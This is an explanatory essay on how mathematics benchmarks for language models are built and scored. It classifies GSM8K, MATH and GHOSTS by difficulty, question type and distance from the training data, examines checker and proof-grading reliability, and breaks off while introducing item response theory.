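# Designing mathematics benchmarks for language models by difficulty, question type and distance from the training data

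## How a mathematics benchmark works and three ways to sort its questions

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text. Two of the best-known benchmarks are GSM8K, with about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign that the model is better at mathematics. How reliable that sign is depends on which questions are in the set. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) proposed sorting questions by difficulty, by the type of answer they require, and by how likely they are to differ from the model's training data. They did this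 while building GHOSTS, a dataset of 709 questions, and noted that existing datasets were far from covering all combinations of the three.

### From a question to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The word problems matter as a sample of a much larger set of possible questions, and an unrepresentative sample can make conclusions unreliable. For example, AIME, an American competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a bad guide to how well it works with large numbers.

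A benchmark consists of items, each made up of a question and a rule for scoring answers to it. To test a model, a researcher sends it the question as a prompt and records the reply. For GHOSTS, the researchers opened a new session for every prompt so that earlier questions could not influence later answers. A researcher may also supply background or worked examples with the question, or let a person work through the problem with the model, but *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all datasets use the question alone. Replies also vary from one run to the next, which is a reason to ask a model the same question several times and average the results.

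Exact match is the most common way to score a reply. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks use it for at least some items. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the checker as a program that extracts part of the reply, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The checker may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A program that compares characters will reject "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". It will also reject "all real numbers except -4" if the reference gives the same set as two intervals, an example from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.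 In another, on 500 items from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

A better program can fix most of that. But because researchers score final-answer questions only on a short result, a lucky guess or a bad argument that happens to end in the right number would still earn full marks.

A proof has no short result to compare, so somebody has to read it. The raters of GHOSTS gave each reply 1 to 5 points, and graders of olympiad problems (problems from competitions for gifted school students) usually give 0 to 7. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours to grade five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts also don't always agree. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems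 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade them independently. The two grades were the same for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. On a set of half a dozen proofs, a gap of a point or two between models may therefore be due to the grader.

Another language model can do the grading instead. It receives the problem and the candidate solution, and sometimes a reference solution and a marking scheme. This works very well for short answers. The grader that Luong and colleagues built agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 replies. Proofs are harder to grade. Ospanov and colleagues tried 20 models, and none matched the expert grades as closely as the two experts matched each other. Some model graders are much too lenient. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Others reject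 valid proofs that follow a different convention. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a grader that failed a valid proof for building a standard family of sets (the Borel sigma-algebra) from closed intervals instead of open ones.

Combining graders helps somewhat. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three cheap models and counted a proof as correct only if all three accepted it. Human graders had passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted this way, so about one in seven was still accepted wrongly.

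The strictest method is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It removes doubt about whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not capture the problem its author had in mind, as Gupta and Joshi point out. They cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included statements that were trivially true and statements that no one could prove.

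The type of question largely determines how it is scored. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, uses a model to grade some groups of problems but adds three human graders for graduate-level proofs, because its creators did not trust a model to grade those alone. When a model does worse on proofs than on final answers, part of the difference may come from the change of grader.

### Training data and what lies outside it

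Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data: this text, the smaller sets of worked problems that developers use for further training, and the benchmarks meant only for testing. Much recent training adds a stage in which the model attempts questions with checkable answers and a program rewards the correct attempts. Final-answer questions suit this stage well, so a current model has probably had more practice with them than with written proofs.

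One can think of the training data as a sample from a distribution in which some kinds of text are common and others rare. A question is in distribution if it resembles the common kinds. "What is 417 times 38?" is in distribution even if those two numbers have never appeared together, because the data contain many similar multiplications. A question is out of distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data. Frieder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that two sets of mathematics problems count as coming from the same distribution only if they share at least their domain, range of difficulty and proof techniques. A question can meet all of those conditions and still be absent from the training data.

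Contamination is narrower and means that the training data contains the test item itself or a close equivalent. Outsiders can seldom check for it because many developers do not publish their training data. They can only judge how likely an item is to be unlike that data. This out-of-distribution (OOD) likelihood is the third axis of the GHOSTS scheme.

### The three axes

An axis is a property used to sort items, and its levels are the values the property can take. The difficulty axis of Frieder and colleagues has four levels, M1 to M4, and the question-type axis has five, Q1 to Q5.

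| Code | Level | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Elementary arithmetic | How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by both 3 and 4? |
| M2 | Symbolic problems | What is the integral of 2048 + 32x³? |
| M3 | Undergraduate and graduate exercises | Show that the intersection of any family of topologies on a set X is a topology on X. |
| M4 | Olympiad problems | On an 8 × 8 chessboard you may switch the colours of all squares in a row, a column or a 2 × 2 block. Can you reach a board with just one black square? |
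| Q1 | Stating facts | What is the definition of a compact set? |
| Q2 | Overview questions | Which are the most important theorems in functional analysis? |
| Q3 | Computation | What is 101³ − 3·101² + 3·101 − 1? |
| Q4 | Proofs and puzzles | The integers 1 to n stand in some order, and a step swaps two neighbours. Prove that an odd number of steps never restores the order. |
| Q5 | Completing a proof | "By the mean value theorem there is a point c between a and a + h such that …" Fill in the missing equation. |

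Every item has a place on both axes. The chessboard puzzle is M4 and also Q4, and the integral is M2 and also Q3.

Each OOD code records a reason to expect that a question is new to the model. D1 stands for an unusual encoding. The integrals in GHOSTS come from a public dataset that uses Polish notation, which puts the operator first, so that 2 + x becomes "+ 2 x". The researchers translated them into ordinary notation and then asked, for instance, "What is the integral of 12 + 6cosh(x)". ChatGPT was very unlikely to have met the question in that form. The unusual encoding here is in the published dataset, and the model sees a normal question. A benchmark builder could instead pose the question in Polish notation, but that would also test whether the model can read the notation.

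D2 is for items whose published solution is extremely short. One problem from Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, a standard text for competition training, is to show that 1 × n rectangles can cover an a × b rectangle if and only if n divides a or b. The book's solutions are so short that a model could repeat one without showing that it understood the problem.

D3 covers prompts worded like spoken dialogue, such as an examiner asking, "And the Hahn–Banach theorem, how does the proof go?" Textbooks rarely use such wording, so it is probably rare in the training data even when the theorem itself appears often.

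### Sixty cells and a missing comparison

A cell is one combination of levels, such as an olympiad-level proof question with a terse published solution. Four levels of difficulty, five question types and three OOD codes give 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells. Frieder and colleagues considered making a separate set of questions for each cell but decided that 60 sets were too many for one research group to select and prepare by hand. They tried instead to cover each level somewhere in the dataset.

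However, the scheme has no code for ordinary prompts, meaning those to which none of the three reasons for expecting a prompt to differ from the training data applies. The textbook exercises in GHOSTS, for example, carry no D code. A model may still not have seen an ordinary prompt before. Suppose a model gets 40% of the items in spoken style right. To tell whether the style made a difference, we also need its result on similar items in textbook wording, scored in the same way. An experiment that uses the OOD axis therefore needs ordinary prompts as a comparison level, which raises the number of cells to 4 × 5 × 4 = 80.

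### What an average can hide

It may seem enough to report results for each axis separately, with one score for easy items and one for hard, and so on. A small invented example shows why it is not. Two models take a test with easy and hard items, some of them final-answer questions and some proofs, and get these shares right:

| Cell | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, final answer | 90% | 70% |
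| Easy, proof | 50% | 70% |
| Hard, final answer | 30% | 50% |
| Hard, proof | 30% | 10% |

If every cell has the same number of items, both models score 50% overall. They also score the same when the items are sorted by difficulty alone (70% on easy items and 30% on hard ones) or by question type alone (60% on final answers and 40% on proofs). Yet their scores differ by 20 points in every cell, and A solves three times as many of the hard proofs as B.

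Cells usually contain unequal numbers of items. If a benchmark of 100 items has 40 easy final-answer questions, 10 easy proofs, 10 hard final-answer questions and 40 hard proofs, model A now scores 56% and B 44%. A is also ahead on easy items (82% to 70%), hard items (30% to 18%), final answers (78% to 66%) and proofs (34% to 22%). If easy proofs and hard final-answer questions instead have 40 items each and the other two cells 10 each, B wins by 56% to 44% and leads at every level of both axes, although neither model has changed. In both versions the two axes are confounded, meaning that they vary together. Most easy items are of one question type and most hard items are of the other, so nobody can tell from the single-axis scores which property is responsible.

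Real models can also rank differently on different types of question. Luong and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on olympiad problems. Grok 4 led on short answers, by 73.1% to 65.6%. GPT-5 led on proofs, by 59.0% to 46.7% on the easier of two sets and by 20.0% to 18.6% on the harder one. The short-answer and proof sets contain different problems, with a different spread of difficulty, so question type may not account for the whole reversal, but an average over all the problems would still have hidden it.

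### Two problems with the axes

The GHOSTS scheme lists its difficulty levels in ascending order, but the order is doubtful at the top. In 2024 Frieder and colleagues distinguished two things that make mathematics hard. One is abstraction, meaning how many layers of definition a reader must understand before the statement makes sense. A basic property of topological spaces needs one layer, while the objects of algebraic geometry need several. The other is the ingenuity of the solution. Olympiad problems have elementary statements but require very clever arguments, whereas a graduate exercise may follow almost at once from definitions that take a year to learn. Neither kind of problem is harder in general, so olympiad problems can't simply be ranked above graduate ones. M2 also fits the sequence poorly, because it is defined by method, as the level whose problems a model trained specially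 on symbolic problems could solve.

The distinction shows up in scores. Gonzalez and colleagues took all their problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses, so the level of the course is roughly constant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, passed 100% of the problems on ordinary differential equations and 27.3% of those in combinatorics. The researchers suggest that proofs about differential equations often follow a recipe, while combinatorics more often requires the solver to construct something new. The 272 problems are spread over ten subjects, so each percentage is based on few items, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Two items with the same M3 code can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A benchmark builder who wants to know why would have to rate abstraction and ingenuity separately.

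Another defect is that the OOD codes do not form a scale. An unusual encoding and a spoken style both concern the wording of the question. A terse published solution concerns the answer, and the problem may well be in the training data word for word, since Engel's book is widely used. D3 is therefore not further from the training data than D1, and a fall in score from D1 to D3 would not mean that the model copes badly with greater novelty. The codes can also overlap. If an examiner put one of Engel's problems to a student aloud, the item would qualify for both D2 and D3. Three separate yes-or-no marks would be more accurate, with an ordinary prompt having none of them, but they would allow eight combinations on this axis and raise the total from 80 cells to 160.

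## What GSM8K, MATH and GHOSTS contain and what they leave out

To find out which cells a benchmark fills, somebody has to read and sort its items. GSM8K and MATH come first because developers have used them more than any other mathematics datasets to test language models. GHOSTS is also worth sorting because it was designed to cover what other datasets had missed.

### GSM8K

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wanted a dataset that would be difficult but not impossible for the models of the time. For this dataset, GSM8K, they had people write about 7,500 new problems for training and 1,000 for testing, and tried to avoid problems that differ only in superficial details. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. None needs more than early algebra, and the great majority can be solved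 without a variable. The researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

The writers supplied worked solutions in plain English, but a model's score depends only on the final number. The reference number can be wrong. In one of the three examples that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, for a total of 22, so 14 of the 36 cans are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total and ends with 11, so an exact-match program would mark the correct answer, 14, wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. One bad example doesn't refute that, but they based the estimate on how often workers agreed on an answer, which can miss a mistake that several workers share.

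### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. An easy problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). A harder one is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i.

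Every solution ends with the final answer in a box drawn by a typesetting command, and the scoring program reads only the box in a model's reply. To make exact-match scoring work, the researchers fixed a form for answers, such as simplified fractions and polynomials with the highest power first. The program also treats common variants like 0.5 and 1/2 as equal.

Each problem also has a difficulty level, from 1 for the easiest problems in its subject to 5 for the hardest, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition training. Hendrycks and colleagues note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 3 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. The subjects share some reference points, since the first few problems of the AMC 8 (a contest for younger pupils) are often level 1 and AIME problems are level 5.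 But a single score for level 3 still averages over seven scales that may not match, and it depends on how many problems come from each subject. The subject labels also contain errors. While building GHOSTS, Frieder and colleagues found a plain arithmetic problem filed under counting and probability.

For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and calculated by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). Three others solved 13, 14 and 15. A student with a perfect AMC 10 score and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each solved 18 (90%), and the medallist's two misses were arithmetic slips.

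In their 2024 survey of datasets, Frieder and colleagues cite this small test when they equate a score above 90% on MATH with the ability of an IMO gold medallist. The test doesn't support that comparison. The medallist had three minutes per problem and no calculator, and 18 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 70% and 97%. Most importantly, the IMO requires proofs, which MATH doesn't test.

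### Scores in 2021 and now

The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH problems. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend had continued, a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K. Both forecasts depended on training methods staying the same, but those methods have since changed.

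*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best published results by early 2025 were 94.8% on MATH, by OpenAI's o1, and above 97% on GSM8K. Models have improved a great deal since. Both benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. On GSM8K, 97% is close to the highest score a perfect solver could get if one or two in a hundred of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong.

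### One corner of the grid

GSM8K's problems are elementary arithmetic (M1) and ask for a computation (Q3), so the benchmark covers one of the 20 pairs of difficulty and question type.

MATH is harder to place, because the difficulty axis has no level for high-school competitions. Frieder and colleagues included 138 MATH problems in GHOSTS and coded them M1, M2 and M3 for difficulty and Q3 and Q4 for question type. Q4 covers proofs and puzzles, but it must mean puzzles here because every MATH problem ends in a boxed answer. The use of M3, the level for university exercises, is doubtful, since Xu and colleagues count no college-level problems in the MATH test set. If these codes are accepted, MATH fills six of the 20 pairs of difficulty and question type, including the one that GSM8K fills. Grouping AIME problems with the olympiad problems in M4 could raise that to eight.

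Neither dataset has questions that require a model to state a definition (Q1), survey a field (Q2), complete a proof (Q5) or write a proof from scratch. Neither covers graduate mathematics. Both contain only ordinary prompts on the OOD axis, so all 60 cells with a D code are empty.

A dataset's position on the OOD axis can also change while its items stay the same. Cobbe and colleagues had the GSM8K problems written from scratch, so no model had been trained on them before 2021, but they have been on the web ever since. Many of the MATH problems were already on a public website when Hendrycks and colleagues collected them.

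### Why so many questions have short answers

Frieder and colleagues attribute the narrow range of questions to scoring. Scoring is easiest to automate when the answer is a single number or term, and they found that most datasets ask for answers of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues listed among the advantages of MATH that it can be marked without a theorem-proving system. Asking for other kinds of answer takes a lot of work. GHOSTS has 709 prompts, about a seventh as many as the MATH test set, and devising them and rating the replies took several hundred hours.

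The expense of human marking explains the lack of proofs better than it explains the other omissions, because a program can mark some of the other missing question types too. For example, "Which theorem justifies this step?" has a short, unique answer, and so does a request for a missing equation. Such questions may be missing partly because they are harder to obtain. Competitions publish thousands of problems with answers attached, whereas somebody has to make each gap-filling question by choosing what to cut from a proof.

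### What GHOSTS contains

The 709 prompts of GHOSTS come in six parts, which Frieder and colleagues divide further into 17 files.

| Part | Prompts | Content | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability | M3, Q4 |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Proofs and worked solutions with a passage removed | 60 prompts: M3 with Q1, Q2, Q5; 102 prompts: M1, Q5 |
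| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Problems from Engel's training book | M4, Q4, D2 |
| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Integrals converted from Polish notation | M2, Q3, D1 |
| MATH | 138 | A sample of MATH | 100 prompts: M1, M2, M3 with Q3, Q4; 38 prompts: M1 with Q3, Q4 |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | Definitions and named theorems, in spoken style | M3, D3 with Q1, Q2, Q5 |

The codes apply to whole files, so a file with three difficulty codes and two question types could contain all six combinations or only some of them. Counting every combination the codes allow therefore gives an upper limit on the number present. The grid below shows which parts could contain each combination of difficulty and question type.

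| | Q1 Facts | Q2 Overview | Q3 Computation | Q4 Proofs and puzzles | Q5 Completing a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | – | – | MATH | MATH | Holes |
| M2 | – | – | MATH; Integration (D1) | MATH | – |
| M3 | Holes; Search (D3) | Holes; Search (D3) | MATH | Grad-Text; MATH | Holes; Search (D3) |
| M4 | – | – | – | Olympiad (D2) | – |

At most 11 of the 20 pairs of difficulty level and question type contain an item. If every code applies to at least one item in its file, only two of the 11 are in doubt, M2 with Q4 and M3 with Q3, which both depend entirely on two MATH files. Coverage is much thinner when the out-of-distribution axis is included.

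| Axes combined | Filled, at most | Filled if ordinary prompts count as a fourth OOD level |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and question type | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Difficulty and OOD | 3 of 12 | 6 of 16 |
| Question type and OOD | 5 of 15 | 10 of 20 |
| All three | 5 of 60 | 15 of 80 |

All 12 codes appear somewhere in GHOSTS, as Frieder and colleagues intended. But each OOD code appears at only one level of difficulty: unusual encodings with symbolic problems, terse solutions with olympiad problems, and spoken style with university material. Difficulty and OOD likelihood are therefore confounded. If a model does badly on the D2 items, we can't tell whether the cause is the terse solutions or the difficulty of olympiad problems, because GHOSTS has no olympiad problems without the D2 code. The effect of spoken style is a little easier to isolate, because the 60 Holes-in-Proofs prompts at level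 M3 have the same question types in ordinary wording, though on different content.

Some of the codes are also imprecise. Level M1 is for elementary arithmetic, but one M1 file comes from the precalculus section of MATH and includes a question about how often cos(x/4) equals cos x between 0 and 24π.

Copyright reduces the coverage further. Frieder and colleagues took the Grad-Text and olympiad prompts from published books, so they released page references instead of the text. AIMS's *GHOSTS* entry, in an online database run by a Stanford laboratory, lists 478 items with released text, which is the number left without those two parts. Such a set lacks the olympiad problems, all items coded D2, and the exercises that ask for a complete proof. A researcher who wants them has to copy 231 problems out of the books.

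### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 did on GHOSTS

The ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from early 2023. They also show the mistakes people can make when they draw results from a dataset with so many empty cells. The raters were co-authors of the paper, ranging from holders of a master's degree to professors. A reply got 1 if it missed the point of the question, 2 if it addressed the question but was entirely wrong, 3 if it was partly correct, 4 if it was mostly correct and 5 if it was fully correct. For example, a model that gave the prime divisors of 111 as 3 and 6, instead of 3 and 37, would get 3. The pass mark was 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

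Two versions of ChatGPT, from 9 and 30 January 2023, each answered the 709 prompts and 24 reworded olympiad prompts, and GPT-4 answered a subset of 170, giving 1,636 ratings in total. The average rating was 3.20 for the earlier ChatGPT, 3.29 for the later one and 4.15 for GPT-4.

The results by part refer to the earlier ChatGPT and to GPT-4.

| Part | ChatGPT, 9 January 2023 | GPT-4, on the subset |
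|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | Did well on basic set theory and logic, much worse on the rest | Passed four of five files |
| Holes-in-Proofs | Recognised most well-known results, but made erratic mistakes in algebra | Passed |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 75% of replies rated 2, one rated 4, none rated 5 | Failed |
| Symbolic-Integration | Average 2.51 | Average 3.50 |
| MATH | 29% of replies rated 5 | 70% of replies rated 5 |
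| Search-Engine-Aspects | Average 4.30 on naming an object from its description, the best of any file | Passed |

The difference in task could account for the whole gap between ChatGPT's good results on spoken style (OOD code D3) and its poor results on terse solutions (D2). Naming an object from its description takes no logical reasoning, as Frieder and colleagues point out, while olympiad problems can trouble professional mathematicians. The gap therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT copes better with spoken style than with terse solutions.

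GPT-4's average also needs care because it comes from a subset of 170 prompts, ten from each file, which Frieder and colleagues chose so that ChatGPT's ratings would keep the same mean and spread. They describe the subset as a way to compare a model with ChatGPT, not as an absolute measure. Taking ten prompts from every file also reduces the share of Olympiad problems and integrals, ChatGPT's two weakest parts, from 28% of GHOSTS to 12% of the subset. If the selection preserved each file's average, as stated in the main text, ChatGPT's own average would be roughly 0.2 points higher on the subset than on the full set. According to an appendix, the match was to the whole dataset, in which case there would be no such shift. Most of GPT-4's lead remains either way. On the same 170 prompts, it received almost twice as many 5s as ChatGPT and about half as many 1s and 2s.

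The raters also recorded the faults in each reply, using ten error codes and five warning codes. The error codes cover missing information, false or vague statements, miscalculations, five kinds of faulty logic, and breaking the rules of a puzzle. On the MATH problems the most common error was a miscalculation, marked 62 times, often in replies whose reasoning was sound. On the olympiad problems ChatGPT more often broke the rules. For example, it tried to solve a chessboard puzzle that required changes to 32 squares by changing only five.

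These codes can show changes that the average rating misses. In the 24 reworded olympiad prompts, the researchers told ChatGPT to work step by step or added an explicit instruction such as "Prove that". ChatGPT then made fewer false statements and miscalculations but more errors of logic. Its average rating rose only slightly, and marking its answers right or wrong would have shown almost no change.

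### How far to trust the ratings

Nearly every rating is one person's opinion. A second person checked fewer than ten randomly chosen items from each dataset and asked the original rater to reconsider any doubtful score. Because the second person reviewed existing ratings instead of rating the items independently, this check does not measure how often two mathematicians would have agreed. Frieder and colleagues knew that several raters per question would be better but preferred to spend the time on a larger dataset.

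The examples in an early preprint of the paper suggest that more checking was needed. In it, Frieder and colleagues print ChatGPT's three best replies from several parts of GHOSTS. In one, answering the question about cos(x/4) and cos x, ChatGPT correctly reduced the equation to two simpler ones, but then listed only some of the solutions and answered 8. The simpler equations have 14 and 8 solutions in the interval, with two in common, so the right answer is 20. Another of the best replies is a proof that the intersection of a family of topologies is itself a topology. It treats any intersection of open sets as open, which is guaranteed only for finitely many sets. Two replies out of more than a thousand are too few to estimate the error rate, but Frieder and colleagues would presumably have taken particular care in checking the examples they chose to print.

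The choice of raters is also a confounder, because more senior mathematicians rated the harder prompts. If professors are stricter or more lenient than graduate students, the difference will look like an effect of difficulty. Single replies are also noisy. The two ChatGPT versions received about the same number of 4s on the subset, but fewer than half of those 4s were for the same prompts.

None of this casts much doubt on the large differences, such as the one between naming definitions and solving olympiad problems. But the ratings are too imprecise to support conclusions about smaller ones, such as the 0.09-point difference between the two versions of ChatGPT.

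### Surveys of the wider field

The 2024 survey by Frieder and colleagues sorts 31 datasets by level. Sixteen are at school level, from word problems to high-school competitions and college entrance exams, and only five are at college level or above. The rest are olympiad datasets or mixtures. Almost all 31 use the kind of question found in a textbook.

The survey contrasts this with what mathematicians would want from an assistant. They might ask whether a proof actually constructs the object it claims exists, request a counterexample, check whether somebody has already proved a statement, or want a faulty argument repaired. They would also go back and forth with the assistant, which single-turn questions do not allow. The survey lists six types of question and names GHOSTS as the only natural-language dataset that covers four of them. Several of the same people built GHOSTS, so this judgment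 is not independent, but the tables above confirm that its range of question types is unusually broad.

The university-level and olympiad proof benchmarks described earlier, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, fill cells that were almost empty when Frieder and colleagues wrote. But a new benchmark usually covers a small region in depth. In a 2026 review of 120 studies, Amjad and colleagues found that researchers still tend to study arithmetic, competition problems, theorem proving and university mathematics separately. They also judged that current benchmarks don't adequately test models on out-of-distribution questions, because many rely on fixed problem templates. Their review compares whole benchmarks and doesn't classify individual items, so it can't provide cell counts like those for GHOSTS. Still, the pattern they describe is what we would expect if most combinations were empty.

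### Datasets that vary several properties at once

A few datasets do vary more than one property. The largest is LILA, which Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues assembled from 20 existing sources in *Līla* (2022). Its roughly 134,000 questions are sorted by area of mathematics (nine levels), complexity of language (three), background knowledge (six) and question format (five). These levels add up to the "23 tasks" in its description, but they allow 9 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 810 combinations. LILA consists of 44 smaller datasets, so if each has one label for each property, they cover at most 44 of those combinations. LILA also contains no proofs, because Mishra and colleagues admitted only questions whose answer is a number or an expression.

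LILA tests out-of-distribution questions in a more controlled way than GHOSTS. For each task with more than one dataset, Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned some datasets to training and kept the others for testing, so they knew which questions came from outside the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned a small language model either on one task at a time or on all tasks together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single-task models averaged 0.394 on new questions from the training datasets and 0.238 on the held-out datasets. The model trained on all tasks scored 0.480 and 0.448, so broad training seems to have helped most on unfamiliar datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the held-out datasets may be easier or harder than the others, and some of their questions may have been in the base model's original training data.

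MathCheck, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024), is much smaller but covers every combination of four tasks and four versions of each problem. A model has to solve the problem, decide whether it contains enough information, judge whether a given answer is right, or find the step where a solution goes wrong. The problem may appear in its original form, in new words, with irrelevant details added, or with a different quantity as the unknown. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write variants of 129 GSM8K problems and checked them by hand, which gave 3,096 items. About 85% of the generated material passed.

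All of this is at grade-school level, so MathCheck has no difficulty axis in the sense of M1 to M4. But it shows that one group can fill 16 cells if a model does the drafting, and that a program can mark questions about a solution as easily as questions about an answer. In tests of 26 text-only models, leading ones such as GPT-4o did well throughout the grid, while many others did markedly worse elsewhere in the grid than on ordinary problem solving. Comparisons between tasks need some caution because Zhou and colleagues used a different measure for the two yes-or-no tasks, where guessing is more likely to succeed.

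UGMathBench adds university mathematics. Xu and colleagues took 5,062 problems in 16 subjects from their university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers in the same problem to discourage copying. Each problem comes in three such versions. There are ten answer types, including intervals, equations and lists, compared with three in MATH and one in GSM8K. The checking program has to handle more kinds of answer, but the range of question types is no wider, because entering an interval still involves a computation and UGMathBench contains no proofs.

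Its main score is the share of problems that a model solves in all three versions. OpenAI's o1-mini came first of 23 models with 56.3%, and averaged about 68% over single versions. The average is fairer to compare with o1-mini's 90% on MATH than the 56.3% that Xu and colleagues use, because a MATH problem needs only one correct answer.

They also hold, too strictly, that a model which truly reasons would show no gap between the two scores, and they treat the gap, here nearly 12 points, as a sign of unreliable reasoning. If a model knows how to solve every problem but makes a calculation slip in 5% of its answers, independently, it will average 95% but solve all three versions of only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the problems, a gap of 9 points. People make slips too. On a sample of 100 of the problems, students got 56.5% right at the first attempt and 96.1% by the last.

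## Measuring difficulty from the answers of people and models

The difficulty levels described so far all rest on judgement. M1 to M4 are based on the kind of mathematics, GSM8K is limited to problems for a certain school age, and MATH uses the ratings of a training website. A benchmark builder can instead estimate difficulty from the answers people or models give to the items. The result often differs from what experts expect and depends on which people or models answered.

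### Difficulty by judgement

*OMNI-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) rates each of its 4,428 competition problems from 0 to 10, in steps as small as a quarter of a point. For contests that appear on the rating page of Art of Problem Solving, the researchers copied the rating. For the others, they showed GPT-4o examples from that page and had it choose a rating. The resulting order of contests closely matched a ranking the researchers had drawn up earlier, which they took as support for the ratings. But the earlier ranking drew on the same page, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent ranking would be.

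Gao and colleagues then divided the scale into four tiers and tested 15 models. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 82.2% of the problems in the easiest tier and 63.1%, 49.1% and 42.7% in the next three. The ratings worked less well for weak models. The three with the lowest overall scores all solved a larger share of the third tier than of the second. Mathstral 7B, for instance, solved 15.3% of the third and 10.9% of the second.

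A problem's position in a contest is another common guide to its difficulty. The Putnam, a competition for North American university students, orders its problems roughly from easiest to hardest. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) reports that six models did much worse on levels 5 and 6 than on the other levels, but that level 4 did not fit the pattern. It suggests that this is because people rate long calculations and obscure knowledge as hard, while models handle both fairly well.

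### From right and wrong answers to a difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together from a table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, follows from an assumption about odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose each test-taker has a strength S, each item has a resistance R, and the odds of success are S/R. Doubling a test-taker's strength then doubles the odds on every item. If ability θ is the logarithm of S and difficulty b the logarithm of R, the logarithm of the odds is θ − b. Solving for the probability gives

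P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

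Here are the chances of success for three invented models on three items:

| | Item 1 (b = −1) | Item 2 (b = 1) | Item 3 (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = −1) | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Middling model (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Strong model (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% | 27% |

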